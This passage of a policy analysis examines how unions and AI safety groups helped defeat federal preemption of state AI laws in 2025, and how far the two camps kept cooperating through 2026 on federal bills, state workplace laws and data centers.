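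There is also good evidence that the populist right influenced the vote, some of it from the losing side. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans was "the differentiating factor". He had no credit to claim, although losing to hostility is more comfortable than losing to a better argument. Woolf wrote in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the compromise collapsed after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. Blackburn's complaint about the deal also mentioned "conservatives", a word that appeared in neither the deal nor LawAI's analysis of it, though both covered children and artists. That part of her complaint most likely came from people who thought technology companies had been silencing the right.

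Davis also told AP that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral despite pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks. Axios noted that Trump did stay silent in public. However, Davis's account is the only evidence that his advice influenced Trump, and Cruz's claim that Trump had privately called the deal terrific is evidence against it.

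The legal analysis and the phone calls probably worked together. LawAI's argument gave Blackburn a respectable reason to break an agreement with a committee chairman whose help she needed, and Bannon and Davis made the agreement harder for her to keep. Both mattered more because Hawley, Paul and Johnson had already brought the count to within one vote.

Catastrophic risk hardly came up. Neither Blackburn nor Cruz mentioned it on the floor, and the harms Blackburn listed afterwards were copyright infringement, cloned voices and sexual abuse material. Greene came closer when she warned that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. According to The Texas Tribune, the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group, was preparing to raise the subject with conservatives through advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax that would remind viewers of Cruz's past alarm about AI "going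 rogue". There is no sign that this influenced any senator.

For this reason Transformer called the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to let the moratorium pass as long as she thought it spared laws on children and artists. Transformer also guessed that a moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws like SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against extreme harms.

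A ban on frontier AI laws alone might have met less opposition. It would have left in place Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the deepfake laws that the governors wanted to keep. Unions would also have had less reason to fight it, since it would not have affected workplace AI laws. Paul would still have objected, because he opposed federal orders to the states on any issue, and Hawley might have resisted anything that technology companies wanted. Even with both men's votes, opponents would have needed two more Republicans and every Democrat to remove the ban. The AI safety groups won in 2025 partly because Cruz's proposal also threatened many laws that other people wanted to protect.

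### What labor contributed

Most lists of the moratorium's opponents include unions, but there is little other evidence that unions affected the vote. In their accounts of how the moratorium was defeated, AP, Axios and Transformer do not credit any union with winning over a senator.

Teamsters president Sean O'Brien, whose ties to Republicans made his union look like the most likely exception, sent his letter to senators on June 25. Privacy Daily had reported Blackburn, Hawley and Paul as opponents nearly two weeks earlier, so the letter did not recruit them, though O'Brien may have strengthened their opposition.

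There is just as little evidence that senators worried about jobs. CalMatters reported that the Republican dissenters had argued, among other things, that the moratorium would endanger employment. The only dissenter it named was Greene, who sits in the House, and it quoted her on federalism. Paul said he objected because of states' rights. Blackburn mentioned neither unions nor layoffs in her floor speech or her later article. She did defend musicians, many of whom belong to unions that had signed the AFL-CIO's letter, but she defended them as owners of voices and likenesses that others were copying.

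The opponents needed every Democratic vote, and all the Democrats voted to strike. Unions have supported Democrats for decades and might have mattered more to them, but it is doubtful that anyone had to hold the Democrats together on this amendment, because they voted as a bloc on several others that night.

Other organizations did repeat labor's arguments. While ARI was lobbying Congress, MacKenzie told The Texas Tribune that states had to be free to deal with new problems over the next decade, and his first example was "workforce concerns".

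Cruz was the only senator to blame a labor leader by name. In his speech he said that Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT, had spoken out against the moratorium, and he listed her with Communist China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and "radical leftwing groups". He left out the 17 Republican governors. The list looks designed to embarrass Blackburn in front of other Republicans, so it is weak evidence of who had beaten him. By coincidence, the AFT was the only national union that had signed all four of the letters AI safety groups had also signed.

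## Whether unions and AI safety groups cooperated beyond the 2025 vote

The moratorium's opponents agreed on little beyond removing it. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," said Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry. Kak thought it was harder to say what they did want. Unions and AI safety groups first had to fight federal preemption again, but over the next 17 months they could have shown broader agreement by turning down a better offer together, writing common demands, or backing each other's bills.

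### The defense bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise pushed to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members on November 20 on behalf of 64 unions. Its president, Liz Shuler, cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. AI safety groups often argue for that trade-off. Shuler's own examples were about work, such as employers using AI to cut jobs and undermine workers' rights.

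Scalise gave up in early December, conceding that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited the defeat to child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump allies such as Steve Bannon, and leftists such as Senator Bernie Sanders, but not to unions. That may be unfair to the AFL-CIO, but the federation had again written alone, so unions and AI safety groups opposed preemption separately.

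President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of their BEAD broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but states can weaken their own laws under pressure. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one based on notice requirements, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

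### Preemption in exchange for safety rules

Until 2026, opponents of preemption could reply that Congress was offering nothing in place of the state laws. That changed on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, who had championed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but let them keep laws on how people use or deploy one. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

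In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have had to report safety incidents and submit to audits by licensed outside organizations. For workers, the draft included training programs and a research hub to study AI's effect on employment. It therefore offered AI safety groups much of what they wanted and unions rather little, which made it a good test of whether the two would keep cooperating.

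Unions and AI safety groups kept cooperating after the 2025 vote, at least in public. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union AFT and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union answered "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, and said they were echoing the AFL-CIO. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had begun running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's state before the draft came out.

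According to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, Encode joined ARI, Demand Progress and others in collecting thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters. ARI also held a press conference with union leaders, civil rights advocates and child-safety advocates. This was a real change from a year earlier, when ARI had presented Republican state legislators to the media, though a press conference takes much less work than a shared lobbying campaign.

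FLI had stated its terms in March, when the White House asked Congress for preemption. *Statement* (Jones, 2026) quotes FLI's head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, rejecting any framework that included preemption "without meaningful guardrails". That wording leaves room for FLI to accept preemption if the guardrails are good enough.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had helped analyze the moratorium's legal text in 2025, explained what such a deal might look like. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed and argued that state laws are not enough on their own. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory safety plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires audits but lets companies pick and pay their auditors without detailed rules, so auditors will compete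 to be lenient. A federal agency could license the auditors and set minimum standards for the plans.

Bullock still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would have preempted too much. The draft defined "development" to include choosing what to train a model for, fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe to release. Courts would probably consider what a state law does in practice rather than what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court threw out a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same logic, a law on how a chatbot must behave might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock expected the draft to preempt Colorado's new law, some of California's rules on automated decisions, and a Texas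 law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

Bullock wrote that an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community would probably have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had replaced only the state frontier AI laws. This is one lawyer's prediction, but it is consistent with Carson's openness to narrow preemption in 2025 and Kleinman's statement in March. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also liked the audits but insisted that states should keep the lead. Much of the unity of June 2026 therefore depended on one clause that the sponsors could rewrite.

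The unions also had conditions for accepting preemption, although "Hard no" implies they had none. On June 18 AFT, SEIU, CWA and the public employees' union AFSCME signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). So did the Alliance for Secure AI, but the AFL-CIO, ARI, Encode and FLI are not on the list. Demand Progress and its cosigners had rejected every version of the moratorium, but now they wrote that Congress should not override state laws until it offered "far stronger protections" in each area affected. A union that holds to this would not accept weaker rules on hiring in exchange for strong rules on catastrophic risk, but an AI safety group might.

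The next House bill made that choice less likely. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. That is close to the trade Bullock wanted. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill would keep state rules for organizations that deploy AI. Most workplace AI laws should therefore survive, because they apply to employers. On November 19, 2026, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal one. Unions and AI safety groups had both been asking for this, though they would have to accept whoever decides which law is more protective. At the end of November the bill was still being rewritten, and in January it goes to a House with a Democratic majority.

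The Senate talks could test the alliance harder. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a September Reuters report on a draft by Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell how many state laws it would override. The power to block a model goes well beyond the plans and reports that the state frontier AI laws require, and an AI safety group might give up a good deal of state authority to get it. By late September, however, Congress looked unlikely to act before the midterm elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us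 all’* (2026).

### Common demands

Unions and AI safety groups had meanwhile begun to endorse demands of their own. On March 4, 2026, FLI announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, says the coalition behind it wrote the declaration in several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, which suggests more contact than signing a circulated letter would have required. Its supporters included AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology arm. Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio endorsed it as individuals.

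That spring, the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other organizations organized a letter to Congress, which ARI and Encode signed. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces the letter. FLI added its name after the letter had been sent. The AFL-CIO itself also signed, although it had not joined any of these three groups on the main letters of 2025.

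| | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Economic Policy Institute letter | Demand Progress letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union signers | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, AFT, SAG-AFTRA | AFL-CIO and its Tech Institute, AFT, AFSCME, CWA, SEIU, UFCW and others | AFT, AFSCME, CWA, SEIU and others |
| AI safety groups | FLI | ARI, Encode, FLI | Alliance for Secure AI |
| On work | FLI's president presented it as a response to a "race-to-replace humans" | Put workers' rights and livelihoods at the core of any federal AI law | Mentions biased hiring |
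| On catastrophic risk | Keep humans in charge of AI | Nothing specific | Leave states free to stop AI from helping to build weapons |
| On federal law | Labels for bots, no legal personhood for AI, criminal liability for some executives | A floor, not a ceiling | A floor, not a ceiling |

The two spring documents partly answer Kak. AI safety groups signed a letter about surveillance, discrimination and lost livelihoods that does not mention catastrophe, and union bodies signed a declaration that starts with human control over AI. But the signers gave up little. The Economic Policy Institute letter praises members of Congress who have introduced bills for workers but does not endorse any particular bill. The declaration has 33 principles, so each organization can care about different ones. Neither document commits signers to rejecting a federal law that gives them what they want and their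 partners nothing, although the phrase "a floor, not a ceiling" comes close to such a commitment.

In the June letter, Demand Progress and its cosigners took up an argument about catastrophic risk that came from AI safety groups. They had barely mentioned biological weapons in 2025, but now they based their main legal argument on them. If a state forbids an AI model to help somebody make a bioweapon, they wrote, the company can comply only by training the model differently, so a ban on state regulation of AI development would cancel the law. CWA, whose national union had not signed Demand Progress's 2025 letters, signed this one. Actors' Equity, the Musicians, IFPTE and National Nurses United had signed in 2025 but did not sign this time, so there was no net gain in unions.

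Weingarten went furthest, saying in September 2026 that "AI safety must be the priority" and that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. No union leader had said anything similar in the 2025 letters. But AFT had already signed with AI safety groups more often than any other national union, so her statement is weaker evidence of a shift in the labor movement than the same statement from the Auto Workers or the Steelworkers would be. Despite her alarm, AFT still trains teachers to use AI in a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

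### Each other's state bills

Supporting a partner's bill is a bigger commitment than signing a letter, because legislatures have limited time and lobbyists can ask for only so many favors. The clearest case of a union supporting a partner's frontier AI bill came before the moratorium. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a frontier AI bill co-sponsored by Encode, but Newsom vetoed it. In California, a bill's sponsor is the organization that brings it to a legislator and campaigns for it. Encode was also a sponsor of SB 53, the narrower frontier AI law that Newsom signed in 2025.

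The June 2026 letter is at least indirect evidence that unions supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. AFT, AFSCME, CWA and SEIU signed the letter, which defended states' power to pass such laws and called federal rules for safety audits a legitimate proposal. They signed to keep the state laws in place, which is easier than helping to pass them.

California's unions won their own bills on September 30, 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) announced that Newsom had signed four measures it had sponsored, three of them with the Teamsters:

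- SB 947 forbids employers to discipline or fire workers by AI without human oversight and corroborating data. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.
- SB 951 makes employers give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and orders a state study of AI's effect on hiring.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, one of the abuses the AFL-CIO had described to Congress in 2025.
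- AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems.

Newsom also signed AB 1979, sponsored by the nurses' union CNA, which keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals. Every sponsor named for these five bills is a labor organization. Groups can support a bill in hearings without sponsoring it, so Encode or ARI may still have helped. But unions chose the workplace bills, Encode helped choose the frontier bills, and neither side needed the other's approval to go ahead.

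The concerns of unions and AI safety groups overlap less than their shared language about "guardrails" suggests. One kind of law might require a manager to review an AI system's decision to fire someone, while the other might require a safety plan for a model that could help build a weapon. Neither would address the other's problem. Both kinds require human control, but over different people's decisions, so the two groups can support each other's laws but have no urgent reason to.

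### Data centers

A dispute among the unions has limited what they can offer any partner. Building trades unions want the work of building data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, reports that electricians' and plumbers' unions have formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data center construction. The Teamsters, by contrast, want a human safety operator in every robotaxi and autonomous truck, and the AFL-CIO is pushing state legislatures to restrict AI at work.

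The building trades have a lot at stake in data-center construction. Spending on it reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction, according to *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8 percent lower than a year before. In northern Virginia, one local of the electrical workers' union has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. Its political coordinator, Don Slaiman, defended data centers in *The New York Times* in August. Tyler Turner, president of the office workers' union OPEIU, replied in *The Guardian* that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible.

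The AFL-CIO, led by Liz Shuler, has members on both sides of the debate over AI data centers. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that leaders of the federation's 65 unions called for significant AI regulation at its convention in June, but also saw opportunities for union labor to build data centers. Mills Rodrigo argues that this division has kept the federation from siding with the seven in ten Americans who oppose AI data centers in their area. Weingarten appeared with Bernie Sanders when he unveiled a bill for a national moratorium on building data centers, but she said that AFT does not support one.

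An AI safety group that wanted to slow AI by limiting the supply of computing power would be asking electricians and plumbers to give up their best source of work, and the AFL-CIO could hardly join it. Audits, incident reports and rules on firing by algorithm take no work away from the building trades. That is probably why the federation could sign a letter on workers' rights with ARI, Encode and FLI in the same year that some of its members partnered with OpenAI.

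The split also affects state power. In November 2026, Kak's AI Now Institute objected to a permitting bill in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), arguing that the bill would speed up data-center construction and preempt the few means that states, localities and tribes have of holding technology companies to account. The bill divided Democrats, but the House passed it in December and sent it to Trump, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). If the institute reads the bill correctly, Congress has voted to override states on where the industry may build, after twice refusing to override their regulation of AI products.
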